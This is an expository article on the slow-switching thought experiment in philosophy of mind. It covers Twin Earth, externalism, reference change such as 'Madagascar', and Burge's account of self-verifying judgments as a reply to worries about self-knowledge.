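# Slow switching: how concepts can change their referent without the thinker noticing

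## Twin Earth, the unknowing traveller and the problem of self-knowledge

Slow switching is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A person unknowingly moves from Earth to a planet that looks the same but has a different chemical compound in its lakes and taps, and stays there. Many philosophers hold that after a long enough stay, the traveller's word "water" and the concept behind it come to refer to the new liquid, and that nothing in the traveller's experience marks the change. Tyler Burge discussed such cases in 1988, and Paul Boghossian based an argument on them in 1989. Philosophers have disagreed about them ever since, because the traveller seems to lose track of what her own thoughts are about.

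The story presupposes externalism, the view that a thought's content depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. Burge calls this view anti-individualism. A thought's content is what it represents, as opposed to how it feels or what causes it in the brain.

### Twin Earth

Twin Earth comes from Hilary Putnam, who introduced it in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and retold the story at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He used it to argue that nothing can satisfy both of two assumptions about meaning that philosophers had long made together. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of (for "rabbit", all the rabbits).

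Twin Earth is like Earth in nearly every respect, down to people who speak English. But the liquid they call "water" is not H2O. It has a long and complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. It quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the seas. Philosophers often call it twater.

In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lived on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth. If we ignore the fact that a human body is mostly H2O, they were exact duplicates, with the same feelings and the same interior monologue. Putnam claims that Oscar's word "water" already referred to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, although it would have taken their scientists about fifty years to find this out.

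Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750, and Putnam explains why this would have been a mistake by looking at how people teach such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes that it holds the same liquid as most of what the speakers around her call "water". If the glass holds gin, the lesson fails and she would withdraw it. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, which may take a great deal of research to settle. Later chemists could therefore correct Oscar's mistake without changing what the word meant.

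In a more ordinary example, Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly alike. His word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference and he relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labor. His slogan that "meanings" just ain't in the head means that psychological states do not determine what people refer to, since two people can be in the same state and yet refer to different things.

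So far this concerns words and what they refer to. Extending the argument to thoughts requires a further assumption, that content determines reference, so that two concepts with the same content cannot refer to different things. The assumption allows concepts with different contents to refer to the same things, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well do. Oscar refers to H2O and Twin Oscar to XYZ, so by this assumption their concepts differ in content. Since the two men are alike on the inside, what is inside them does not alone fix that content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts how Colin McGinn and Burge soon applied Putnam's point about words to beliefs and other attitudes. The point carries over because Oscar's belief that there is water in his glass is true if the glass holds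 H2O, whereas his twin's belief is true if it holds XYZ. Anyone who denies that content determines reference can accept everything Putnam said about what the two words refer to and still insist that the twins think the same thoughts.

Burge extends the argument by varying a community's usage instead of the chemistry. The patient in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, the same pains and the same words heard in the same order, in a community whose doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments. There he would be right about his thigh, but he would not be thinking about arthritis, since none of his words would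 mean arthritis and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the notion. The argument depends heavily on counting the original patient as thinking about arthritis even though he half misunderstands what it is, which some critics refuse to do. Burge replies that we ordinarily take people at their word in such cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a similar example about sofas. Oscar thinks that sofas are delightful. Twin Oscar uses the same sentence, but his community also calls broad, overstuffed armchairs "sofas", so his thought is partly about armchairs. The difference comes entirely from what other people mean by the word, not from any hidden chemical structure. Philosophers therefore distinguish physical externalism, where the difference lies in the thinker's physical surroundings, from social externalism, where it lies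 in how the thinker's community uses words. In a real case observed by the philosopher Peter Ludlow, British and American speakers swap "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who know equally little about salad can therefore both say "chicory is delicious" and be praising different plants.

### Knowing one's thoughts from the armchair

Armchair self-knowledge is knowing what one is thinking without investigating the outside world. Knowledge gained by introspection counts. Writers on this subject often call such knowledge a priori, meaning only that it doesn't require investigating the outside world. This can mislead newcomers, since elsewhere the term usually suggests mathematics and logic.

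The claim that people have such knowledge is fairly modest. Descartes held that a person could neither be wrong about her present thoughts nor fail to notice them. Few would now defend that view of beliefs and desires, since people deceive themselves and cognitive scientists posit many thoughts that never reach awareness. Boghossian argued in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) that people still know their own thoughts in a different way from other people's. You infer what a colleague thinks from what she does and says, but you normally know what you think without consulting any evidence, and it would be odd for anyone to ask you for some.

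Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher, had denied this difference. On his account people learn about their own minds as they learn about everyone else's, by observing behaviour. Boghossian's reply is hard to get round. A thought crosses your mind, say that even bad composers now and then produce a great aria, and you know straight away that you thought it, before the thought has had any chance to affect what you do. There is no behaviour yet to infer it from. He also offers a regress argument. Suppose a person could know that she has a belief only by inferring it from some other belief that she knows she has. She would first have to know about that other belief, which would take a further inference from yet another, and so on without end. So if she knows any of her beliefs, she must know some of them directly. (The regress assumes that a belief is justified only if the believer grasps how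 her evidence supports it, and not every epistemologist accepts that.)

Self-knowledge also matters outside epistemology. We normally treat a person as the authority on what she thinks, and we would have little reason to if she had to find out the way other people do. We hold people responsible for what they do on purpose, and acting on purpose seems to involve knowing what one has in mind. Similarly, a promise means little if the person making it cannot tell what she is promising. Burge particularly emphasizes critical reasoning, in which a person asks whether one of her thoughts is a good reason for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, it seems absurd to try to evaluate thoughts without knowing what they are.

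### Oscar's move

In the usual version, someone moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and his twin is no longer there. Oscar wakes in what looks like his own bedroom, drinks a glass of XYZ, remarks that the water is cold today and goes to work.

For the first few days, Oscar's word "water" still refers to H2O, so he is wrong when he says that his glass of XYZ contains water. This is a quick switch, an unnoticed move too recent to have changed any of his concepts. If he stays, he washes in XYZ, cooks with it and talks about it with neighbours who have never come across anything else. Externalists say that his "water" eventually comes to refer to XYZ, whether the new concept displaces the old one or joins it. He has then undergone a slow switch, and he is right when he says that there is water in his glass, even though he has learned nothing that would correct his earlier mistake.

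Oscar does not notice the change. A person in his position would find "no difference in the way things 'feel'", a phrase of Burge's quoted in the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004). Twin Earth looks like Earth, and its people behave like his old neighbours. Boghossian adds that the traveller may never have heard of Twin Earth, or of the idea that content depends on surroundings. As far as he knows, he has always lived on Earth.

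A quick switch doesn't change the content of Oscar's concept, because for an externalist that content depends on the surroundings in which he learned and used it, and he has had a lifetime of H2O and only a morning of XYZ. His first glass on Twin Earth is like Putnam's glass of gin, in that he wrongly takes it for more of the liquid he has always called "water". If content followed whatever liquid was nearest, nobody could mistake anything for water, because the concept would change with each new glass. The same goes for his social surroundings, since on that first morning the people who taught him his words, and whose correction he would have accepted, are all back on Earth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that content depends on how a person is committed to the things around him, and that this commitment builds up gradually, so a sudden move would not typically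 change content at once.

Boghossian doesn't say how long a stay it takes for the reference of the traveller's concepts to change, and the argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. It does depend on readers agreeing that reference stays the same at first and changes later, and the support for this is mostly intuition. Experimental philosophers who presented Twin Earth cases to people got differing answers, and some of these philosophers concluded that intuitions alone cannot identify the right theory of reference.

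Suppose, though, that the externalist is right about Oscar. Two claims then pull against each other:

- The content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment.
- A person can know from the armchair what content her thoughts have.

If the content of Oscar's thoughts depends on what liquid comes out of his taps, it seems that he must identify that liquid before he can know what he is thinking. Compatibilists hold that content can depend on the environment in this way and that Oscar can still know what he is thinking without investigating his environment, while incompatibilists deny that both can be true.

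The mere possibility of Twin Earth is not enough to support incompatibilism, and Boghossian himself thought the argument from it too quick. Someone can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand even if he could not tell it from every possible forgery. Likewise, a planet that most people will never visit does not threaten their knowledge of their own thoughts. But Oscar has visited Twin Earth, so the other liquid and the other concept are real alternatives for him. By reflection alone, he cannot tell whether the thought he expresses with "water is wet" is about water or twater. The incompatibilist concludes that Oscar does not know by reflection alone what he is thinking. Burge grants that Oscar cannot tell the two apart but rejects the conclusion, arguing that a thinker makes a judgment such as "I am now thinking that water is wet" true by making it.

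In 1991 Michael McKinsey put forward another incompatibilist argument, which doesn't involve a traveller. If Oscar could know by reflection alone both that he is thinking about water and that such thoughts require certain surroundings, he could deduce facts about the outside world without investigating it. That seems absurd. An answer to the traveller argument need not answer this one, or vice versa.

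If externalism does conflict with self-knowledge, most philosophers would count that against externalism. Pierre Jacob, writing in 2004, found externalism more plausible than anything philosophers believe about introspection, and thought it backwards to test externalism against those beliefs. Boghossian, who called the situation a paradox, could not see how people know their own minds but did not seriously doubt that they do.

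Some philosophers reject externalism. Others add a second, "narrow" kind of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. The problem is smaller for narrow content, since Oscar's stays the same throughout his move. Boghossian doubts that this solves the problem. On the leading accounts, a thought's narrow content depends on its causal role, which is how it interacts with other thoughts and with behaviour. A person cannot tell what a thought's causal role is just by inspecting the thought, any more than she can tell that way what liquid is in the taps.

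Oscar's situation years after his move raises three questions. The first is whether he knows what he is thinking when he thinks that water is wet. The second is whether, when he remembers a thought he had on Earth, he still knows what it was. If asked whether he used to have a concept much like his present one but about a different liquid, he would wrongly say no. The third is whether he can tell if his reasoning is valid. He remembers that he learned to swim in water, sees that the pool in front of him is full of water, and concludes that it is full of the same stuff he learned to swim in. The conclusion is false. If "water" referred to H2O in the memory and to XYZ at the poolside, the argument was also invalid, and he could not have noticed this by reflection alone.

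## How a concept comes to refer to the local kind

In the story of Oscar's move, we assume that a word can change its referent while its user intends to keep using it exactly as before. For a real example, philosophers usually cite the history of a place name.

### Madagascar

In his 1898 book on place names, Isaac Taylor wrote that an earlier form of "Madagascar" had once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied the name to the island off the coast. The philosopher Gareth Evans took up the example in 1973 because nobody involved meant to change what the name referred to. Polo meant to use it as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, yet today it refers only to the island.

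The real history of the name "Madagascar" is more complicated. According to Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, no European was in a position to think about the island until about 1500, when the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias was blown off course and came upon it. His maps probably showed a large island labelled "Madagascar", because of Polo, but he and his crew called the place Saint Lawrence, and it came to be called "Madagascar" only later. John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), puts the decisive shift in the sixteenth century rather than the seventeenth.

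The Madagascar example is a problem for the account of names that philosophers draw from Saul Kripke. On this account, someone first gives a thing a name, which these philosophers call a baptism. Other people then pick up the name from one another, each intending to refer to whatever the person they got it from referred to. The name refers to the thing at the start of this chain, however wrong later speakers are about it. This explains how we can talk about King Arthur or Jonah when most of what we believe about them is legend. The account also allows for deliberate changes. If Kripke names his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he doesn't intend to refer to whatever earlier speakers referred to, so the chain breaks. But nobody deliberately broke the "Madagascar" chain, and it leads back to the mainland, so on this account the name should still refer to the mainland.

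In *The Problem of Reference Change*, Noonan reconstructs Kripke's reply from a discussion printed in 1974. The reply starts with a case of mistaken identity. You see a man raking leaves, take him for Smith and say "Smith is raking leaves", but he is Jones. Your general intention is to use "Smith" for Smith, and you would take the remark back if someone corrected you. On this occasion, though, you also intend to talk about the man in front of you. Kripke suggests that such an occasional intention can become habitual in a whole community, until it overrides the intention to follow earlier speakers. He admitted that this was vague. Michael Dummett thought the account could not be repaired. The intention to refer to what others refer to can fail, as it may have with "Tarock", which now names one card game in Germany and another in Austria. And if we require the intention to succeed, we are left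 with the empty claim that a name keeps its reference as long as people succeed in keeping it.

Oscar's first morning on Twin Earth is much like the leaf-raking case. He has a standing intention to use "water" for the liquid he has always called by that name, and he also intends to talk about what is in his glass. Kripke would suggest that after enough mornings the second intention becomes habitual. We need to know when such a habit changes what "water" refers to.

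Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Suppose an impostor took Napoleon's place while Napoleon was still an obscure officer, and then rose to power and fame. Most of what we associate with the name would come from the impostor, so Evans thinks we would call the impostor Napoleon and say that Napoleon once impersonated an obscure officer. If the impostor had taken over just before Waterloo, we would say that Napoleon didn't fight there.

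He also tells a story about a village youth, nicknamed "Turnip", who goes off to seek his fortune. Many years later a stranger arrives and lives nearby as a hermit, and the few older villagers who remember Turnip mistake the stranger for him. Everyone starts calling the hermit "Turnip". When the older villagers use the name, it still refers to the youth, and if they learned the truth they would say that the hermit isn't Turnip. Once they have died, the remaining villagers may well be using the name for the hermit.

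Evans's story is an awkward precedent for slow switching. Oscar remembers the liquid on Earth just as the older villagers remember Turnip, and their word doesn't change its reference. The name comes to refer to someone else because new speakers replace them. "Madagascar" also had centuries and many generations of speakers in which to change its reference, and Polo's readers had no memories of the mainland region to compare with the island. So these cases show that a word can change its reference against everyone's intentions, but not that it can do so within one person who keeps his memories. Oscar is more like a young villager, though, in that his neighbours on Twin Earth have only ever used "water" for XYZ and he now relies on them to correct him.

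There is also a problem with dominance itself. Noonan points out that Evans explains which source is dominant entirely by how speakers would react if they learned the facts. In Oscar's case, saying that twater has become the dominant source of his "water" information then means little more than that he would go on calling twater "water" if he learned about his move. That may be true, and it gives us a test for the change, but it doesn't explain what causes it.

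Burgess attributes the change in reference to contact with the new referent. In an example of Kripke's, a speaker's only belief about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it. Kripke holds that her word "Gödel" still refers to Gödel. Burgess's explanation, as Noonan reports it, is that she has never had any contact with Schmidt, whereas later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through other people. On this account, Oscar's case is like that of "Madagascar", because he drinks twater every day. Noonan objects that people can introduce a name for something they know only by description, so he sees no reason why an accidental new use should require contact.

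### Samples that set the standard

"Water" refers to a kind rather than a single object, so an account of Oscar's case has to explain what ties a kind word to its kind. Putnam answered that a speaker points to samples and means whatever is the same liquid as those samples. Jane Heal (1998) built on this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* names her as one of only two philosophers who have examined at any length what a traveller is left with after a switch.

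On her reading of Putnam, certain samples set the standard for a term, and the term applies to other things that resemble them. This requires speakers to remember particular specimens and generally be able to recognise them again. A slow switch then has a fairly definite meaning. It happens when specimens from the new environment, which the traveller remembers and can identify, replace the old ones as the standard.

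Suppose Oscar's standard on Earth consists of the lake behind his parents' house, the taps in his old flat and the sea where he spent his summers. When he looks at his first glass on Twin Earth and thinks "water", he takes it to be the same liquid as these, and he is wrong. Ten years later he can point to a different tap, the river he crosses on his way to work and the swimming pool where he takes his children. He would now use these samples to teach the word or settle an argument about it. A new glass of XYZ contains the same liquid as these samples, so he is right to call it "water".

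Heal sees a difficulty in the first few days. If someone asked the traveller then what he meant by "water", he would list what he had a bath in last week, what is in this glass, what he skated on last winter, and what comes out of that tap over there. Some of these samples are H2O and some are XYZ, but he believes that they are all one liquid. Heal asks under what conditions the switch would be complete, and concludes that it probably never is. The traveller's memories do not change their content. He has confused two natural kinds in the sense given in *Confusion and Reference* (a summary of part of the book *Talking About*), which is to believe of two things that they are one.

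Her view is understandable, because new samples add to the old ones without replacing them. Oscar may go twenty years without mentioning the lake behind his parents' house, but he would still put it on the list as long as he remembers it.

Someone who believes in slow switches can reply that mentioning a sample doesn't make it the standard for what a word refers to. Putnam's glass of gin never affected what the teacher's word meant, and Oscar, on his second day, would presumably withdraw his claim that the glass of XYZ was water, just as she would withdraw hers about the gin. This reply supports the usual view that a quick switch changes nothing. But it shows that a slow switch is ever complete only if Oscar, on learning the truth after twenty years, would also withdraw his claim that the lake he swam in as a boy was water. Many people in his position would surely refuse.

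### What the traveller ends up with

Philosophers have described the result of a long stay in several ways, with different implications for ordinary remarks. Suppose Oscar, twenty years after his move, says "I had a bath in water yesterday" and then "I fell into water when I was six". The bath held XYZ, and the pond he fell into held H2O.

| Account | What "water" refers to | Yesterday's bath | The childhood pond |
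|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | XYZ | True | False |
| Addition | XYZ in some uses, H2O in others | True | True |
| One concept for both liquids | Anything that is either H2O or XYZ | True | True |
| Divided reference | Partly H2O and partly XYZ | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Merged file without a referent | Nothing | Not true | Not true |

Replacement is the usual reading. Ludlow and Anthony Brueckner adopt it, and so did Boghossian when he set out his argument, although he found addition more interesting. Burge later wrote that he had never had replacement in mind. *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002) quotes a 1998 footnote by Burge: "Cohabitation was always the assumed case." John Gibbons gives the simplest reason for siding with Burge, which is that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give a person a new concept, but much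 harder to see how it could take an old one away. Ludlow answers that the traveller's causal and social relations have changed, so his earlier contents must fade. Kraay observes that both sides make empirical claims about memory without offering evidence. He still prefers addition, because it lets the traveller remember what he used to think, as Burge believes people normally can.

Addition makes Oscar's word "water" ambiguous, so something has to settle which concept he is using each time. Heal gives an example in which this is hard to do. Oscar says that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that many years ago he drank water with gin in it. If his first "water" is about the liquid around him, and he uses the word in the same sense throughout, then both uses refer to XYZ. But the second "water" reports a memory of Earth, and if we start from that use instead, both refer to H2O. She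 finds no general reason to start from one use rather than the other, and thinks that the better interpretation may depend on what one wants it for. A defender of addition can avoid both conclusions by denying that the two uses share a sense, but then Oscar has changed the subject mid-sentence without knowing it. Jackman, in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, argues for a version of externalism in which the referents of a thinker's concepts vary with context, and offers it as a solution to such cases.

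The name "Madagascar" may be a case of addition. Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, holds that the old name kept its original referent and a new name came into being. If he is right, the best-known real example of a word changing its reference actually involves two words with the same spelling.

A single concept that covers both liquids would make both of Oscar's remarks true without any ambiguity. Kraay notes that Sven Bernecker considered this possibility for the time just after a switch. But Oscar uses "water" as a word for one kind of liquid, and "either H2O or XYZ" isn't one kind. Such a concept would also make an early mistake true. As soon as it covered XYZ, Oscar would be right to call the liquid in his glass "water", even if he had been there for only a few days.

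Ordinary speakers may be less strict than philosophers about what belongs to a kind. Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people to classify things in Twin Earth cases. In the first two studies, participants endorsed two opposing criteria for belonging to a kind, whereas the standard intuition relies on deep causal properties alone. In a further study, cues in the context changed how people classified the same sort of case. The experimenters then extended the results to a real example involving genetically modified organisms and to graduate students at elite universities. If "water" already works by two criteria, Oscar's first glass of XYZ may be water in one sense and not in another. That would weaken the contrast between early error and later truth that the story of a switch depends on. But the participants were only classifying things, and a person can classify a liquid without having any view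 about how a traveller's concepts change over twenty years.

Hartry Field proposed divided reference in 1973. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that the term then partially refers to both. His example was "mass" as Newtonians used it, before the theory of relativity distinguished two quantities that the word could stand for. A sentence containing such a term is true if it is true on both choices of referent, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Oscar's statement that water quenches thirst is therefore true, since it holds for both liquids. His remarks about the bath and the pond are neither true nor false, because each is true on only one of the two choices.

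For Michael Devitt, indeterminacy is one stage in a longer process. In his account, which Michaelson discusses in connection with "Madagascar", each use of a name that rests on perceiving a new object counts against the name's established reference. If enough of these uses accumulate, the name's reference becomes indeterminate for a period, and then the name refers to the new object. If the same holds for "water", the truth of Oscar's two remarks depends on when he makes them. Early in his stay, the remark about the bath is false and the one about the pond is true. In the middle period neither has a definite truth value, and later both have the truth values they would have under replacement.

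The last row of the table comes from thinking of concepts as mental files, each of which stores the information a thinker takes to be about a single thing. Oscar's one file for "water" now holds information from two liquids. One could say that such a file has no determinate referent, but this can mean two things. If it means that the file is indeterminate between H2O and XYZ, then it is divided reference again. If it means that the file refers to nothing, then Oscar's claim that water quenches thirst isn't true. That is hard to accept, since he has been asking for water and getting what he wanted for twenty years.

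François Recanati, who wrote a book on mental files, treats a similar case differently. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Files* describes his example, in which Peter moves to Twin Earth without knowing it and takes Twin-Jo for his sister Jo. When Peter says that Jo doesn't like playing in water now, he uses the name to refer to Twin-Jo, but the mental file he draws on gives him beliefs about Jo. Recanati denies that Peter is confused. Similarly, Oscar's spoken word "water" could refer to the twater in his bath while his mental file was still about water.

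### Goldberg's rules

In 2005 Sanford Goldberg tentatively suggested some rules for deciding what a traveller means on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out as a default with exceptions. By default, we interpret the traveller in terms of the environment he is in now, unless he has only just arrived.

There are two further grounds for an exception. First, Oscar may hold a belief for a reason that makes sense only if we interpret his words as they are used on Earth. Suppose he believes that water contains hydrogen because his teacher once split some in front of the class. That gives him good reason to believe it of H2O but none to believe it of XYZ. Second, he may intend to report a particular event that he remembers and that happened on Earth, such as his fall into the pond. Goldberg is unsure whether either ground is enough by itself, but he thinks it is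 enough if Oscar would also, on learning of his move, reject the interpretation on which his words are about twater.

Under these rules, the remark about the bath gets the default reading and is about XYZ. The remark about the pond reports a remembered event, and if someone told Oscar the whole story, he would very likely say he had been talking about whatever he fell into. That remark is therefore about H2O. Both remarks are true, as they are on the addition account.

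This is a sensible way to treat Oscar's memories, but it depends heavily on what he would disavow, and his first reaction to news of the move might depend on how he was told. If he heard that the liquid in his taps isn't what he grew up with, he might say that he hasn't tasted water for twenty years. If he heard that Earth's lakes hold a different compound from the one everybody around him calls water, he might say that he didn't grow up with water at all. Both reactions make sense, but they may also be decisions about how to use the word from then on, made by a man who now knows that there are two liquids. In that case they aren't good evidence of what he meant before. Noonan's complaint about dominance applies here too, since this approach again offers a hypothetical reaction in place of an explanation.

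### How long it takes

Michaelson compares accounts like Devitt's to a voting scheme. Every use of a word casts a vote for the thing it came from, with older votes perhaps counting for less and votes based on perception counting for more. Some invented numbers show how the scheme would treat Oscar. Suppose that he moves on his thirtieth birthday and that he has the same number of dealings with the liquid he calls "water" on every day of his life. The table gives twater's share of the vote, first with all dealings counting equally, then with the weight of a dealing halving every five years, and then with it halving every year. (If the weight halves every *h* years, the share after *t* years is (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)) / (1 − 2^(−(30 + *t*)/*h*)).)

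| Time since the move (invented figures) | All dealings equal | Weight halves every five years | Weight halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| One year | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| Twenty years | 40% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Twater reaches half the vote | After 30 years | After about 5 years | After about 1 year |

The three columns agree about the first week but then diverge, and by the middle of the stay the answer depends almost entirely on the discount. If every dealing counts equally, twater doesn't reach half the vote until Oscar is sixty. The threshold of half is also arbitrary. If twater needed two thirds of the vote, the switch would take about eight years instead of five in the five-year column, and sixty years in the first column. Externalism doesn't determine which discount or threshold to use. Michaelson considers this a good reason to avoid voting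 schemes, since heavy discounts make reference unstable and light ones leave speakers misusing a word long after they have settled into its new use.

The other accounts don't give a date for the change either. On the addition account, Oscar only has to acquire the new concept, which could happen early, since people often learn a concept from a few examples. But they usually know they are learning something new, whereas Oscar takes each glass for more of what he already knows, and it is unclear how many glasses he would need. If his concept instead comes to cover both liquids, it has to widen at some unspecified point. Divided reference has no sharp beginning and, if it ends, no sharp end, though in Heal's version it may never end.

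Michaelson's own proposal, which seems better at first, is that whether an utterance starts a new use of a name can depend on what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on *Heebie Jeebies* count as the first scat singing only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, Oscar's first remark about the cold water in his glass might start a new use that first morning if he stays for decades, but be a mere mistake if someone takes him home the next day.

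It doesn't tell us when the old use stops, though. Michaelson imagines a hermit called Olop, who is moved while asleep from Madagascar to an exact copy of it and goes on calling the place "Madagascar". Most philosophers would say that Olop takes quite some time to start talking about the copy. Michaelson prefers to say that Olop's first utterance there belongs to the old use of the name and also begins a new one. On this view, until the old use dies out or Olop's attachment to it becomes weak enough, there is no straightforward answer to what the name refers to. He grants that he has no account of when this happens, and adds that anyone who thinks linguistic practices can die has the same problem.

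### Slow Earth

An externalist might say it doesn't matter that we can't date the switch. "Bald" and "heap" are vague, and we don't doubt that there are bald men just because nobody can name the hair whose loss made a man bald. If "refers to XYZ" is vague in the same way, there is no exact day on which Oscar's concept changed. This seems a fair answer to anyone who demands one.

In *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, Mandik (2010) asks what determines how quickly a concept switches. He imagines Slow Earth, a version of Twin Earth on which almost everything takes a hundred times as long. If externalism is true of thoughts about water, it is natural to extend it to thoughts about time, so that people on Slow Earth mean something different by "hour". A traveller who stayed there would eventually mean the same by it as the locals. If a switch takes one year on ordinary Twin Earth, the question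 is whether it also takes one year on Slow Earth, or a hundred, which the locals would count as one.

Oscar would have to slow down along with everything else, or he would notice the difference at once. In one of our years he would then do less than four days' worth of drinking, washing and talking to neighbours. Four days on ordinary Twin Earth is a quick switch and doesn't change what his concepts refer to, so it would be odd if a year on Slow Earth were enough. That favours the longer answer, and with it the idea that the change depends on how much the traveller has done in the new place. But Mandik argues that an externalist who gives this answer contradicts himself about which facts fix the content of thoughts about time. The conflict might arise because the externalist says that what "hour" refers to depends on how long things outside the thinker take, and also that the change in its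 reference depends on how much the thinker has done, however long that takes.

Appealing to vagueness doesn't settle this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the vague period on Twin Earth runs from three months to twenty years after the move. If switching slows down on Slow Earth, the vague period there runs from twenty-five years to two thousand. The two ranges don't overlap, so they remain rival answers however vague each one is. Someone who can't say exactly when grains become a heap still knows that it depends on the number of grains and how they are arranged. In Oscar's case, it is still disputed whether switching depends on years, glasses of water, conversations with neighbours or the samples he would point to if asked.

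## How a thinker knows the thought she is having now

Burge answered the traveller problem in his 1988 paper *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*. He starts from Descartes, who noticed that nobody can be wrong in judging "I am thinking". The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* quote his claim that this example explains more of our self-knowledge than philosophers have generally supposed. Fuller versions of the judgment include what one is thinking, such as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Anyone who makes this judgment is thereby thinking that writing requires concentration, so the judgment is true. Burge calls such judgments basic self-knowledge, and most later writers call them self-verifying.

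### A judgment that contains the thought it reports

Suppose Oscar, at home on Earth, judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". He can't make this judgment without using his concept of water, because the words "water is wet" express the thought he is reporting. In using the concept this way, he thinks that water is wet. "Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, whether or not he believes it or has any other particular attitude to it. The judgment claims only that he is thinking in this sense, so it is true.

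Now suppose that Oscar has lived on Twin Earth for twenty years and that a new concept has replaced his old one. He makes a judgment in the same words. His concept refers to XYZ, so he is thinking that twater is wet. He uses the same concept to report this thought, so he judges that he is thinking that twater is wet, and again he is right. As *Deference and Self-Knowledge* explains, the outside factors that determine the content of a thought also determine the content of the judgment about it.

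Oscar would be wrong only if he thought about twater while reporting a thought about water. Labels on jars can go wrong like this. If he wrote "water" on a jar on Earth and somebody later refilled it with XYZ, the label would be false, because the contents of a jar can change without the label changing. But in the judgment, Oscar uses his concept only once, both to think the thought and to report it. In a passage Kraay quotes, Burge says the content of the judgment is "logically locked" onto the content of the thought it contains.

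The same holds on Oscar's first morning, when he wrongly judges that there is water in his glass. If he also judges that he is thinking that there is water in his glass, that second judgment is correct.

Burge's explanation doesn't depend on how or when a slow switch happens. If Oscar ends up with two concepts, he may use either in his judgment, but he reports the judgment with the same concept he used to make it. If his word "water" refers partly to each liquid, his thought and his report have the same indeterminate content. This is an advantage because philosophers agree so little about which concepts Oscar ends up with.

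Burge's phrase "with this very thought" needs fixing. He uses it to tie the judgment to the thought that water is wet. But T. Parent objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* that if the phrase makes the judgment refer to itself, it ties the judgment only to itself. Parent suggests replacing it with "forthwith", understood as referring to the thought that follows, or leaving it out. Oscar's judgment is true because the thought is part of it. Similarly, nobody can write the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".

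What a judgment claims about the thought it contains also matters. "I am not thinking that water is wet" contains the same thought, so it is false whenever anyone thinks it. "I doubt that water is wet" contains the thought too, but it is true only if the thinker does doubt that water is wet.

Parent's repair assumes that judgments have parts that combine much as words do in a sentence. This is plausible, though it may worry anyone who shares Boghossian's caution about the idea of a language of thought. He kept that idea out of his argument because he thought it would transform the question of self-knowledge.

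Oscar can doubt his judgment even if it can't be false. If someone told him about the move, for example, he might wonder which liquid he is thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes infallible judgments from indubitable ones, and Burge's explanation requires only that the judgment be infallible.

### Conditions that the thinker need not know

An incompatibilist can grant that Oscar's judgment is true and still deny that he knows it, because Oscar may not know the facts that allow him to think about water. Philosophers call these facts enabling conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives causal contact with the liquid as an example. Burge also allows that a person could acquire the concept from other people or even, in a world without water, by working out the idea of an H2O molecule.

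Burge replies that a thinker must meet the enabling conditions but doesn't have to know about them. In perception, for example, you can see a cup on the table only if there is enough light and your optic nerve is working. Yet a child who has never heard of optic nerves can see the cup and know that it is there. Burge calls it "a fundamental mistake" to suppose that she would first have to know what makes her knowledge possible. In the same way, Oscar's dealings with H2O allow him to think about water whether or not he knows about them.

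Burge thinks Descartes made a related mistake. Descartes knew what he was thinking without considering anything physical, and concluded that his thoughts didn't depend on anything physical. But knowing what one is thinking doesn't reveal everything the thought depends on. A person can know that she is thinking about water without knowing that externalism is true.

Boghossian accepts part of this. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* he points out that people can see that a coin is round without knowing anything about molecules, even though its roundness depends on how the molecules at its edge are arranged. But roundness is an intrinsic property, which the coin has regardless of what is around it. If externalism is true, the content of a thought is relational, and Boghossian holds that you can't discover a relational property of a thing just by inspecting it.

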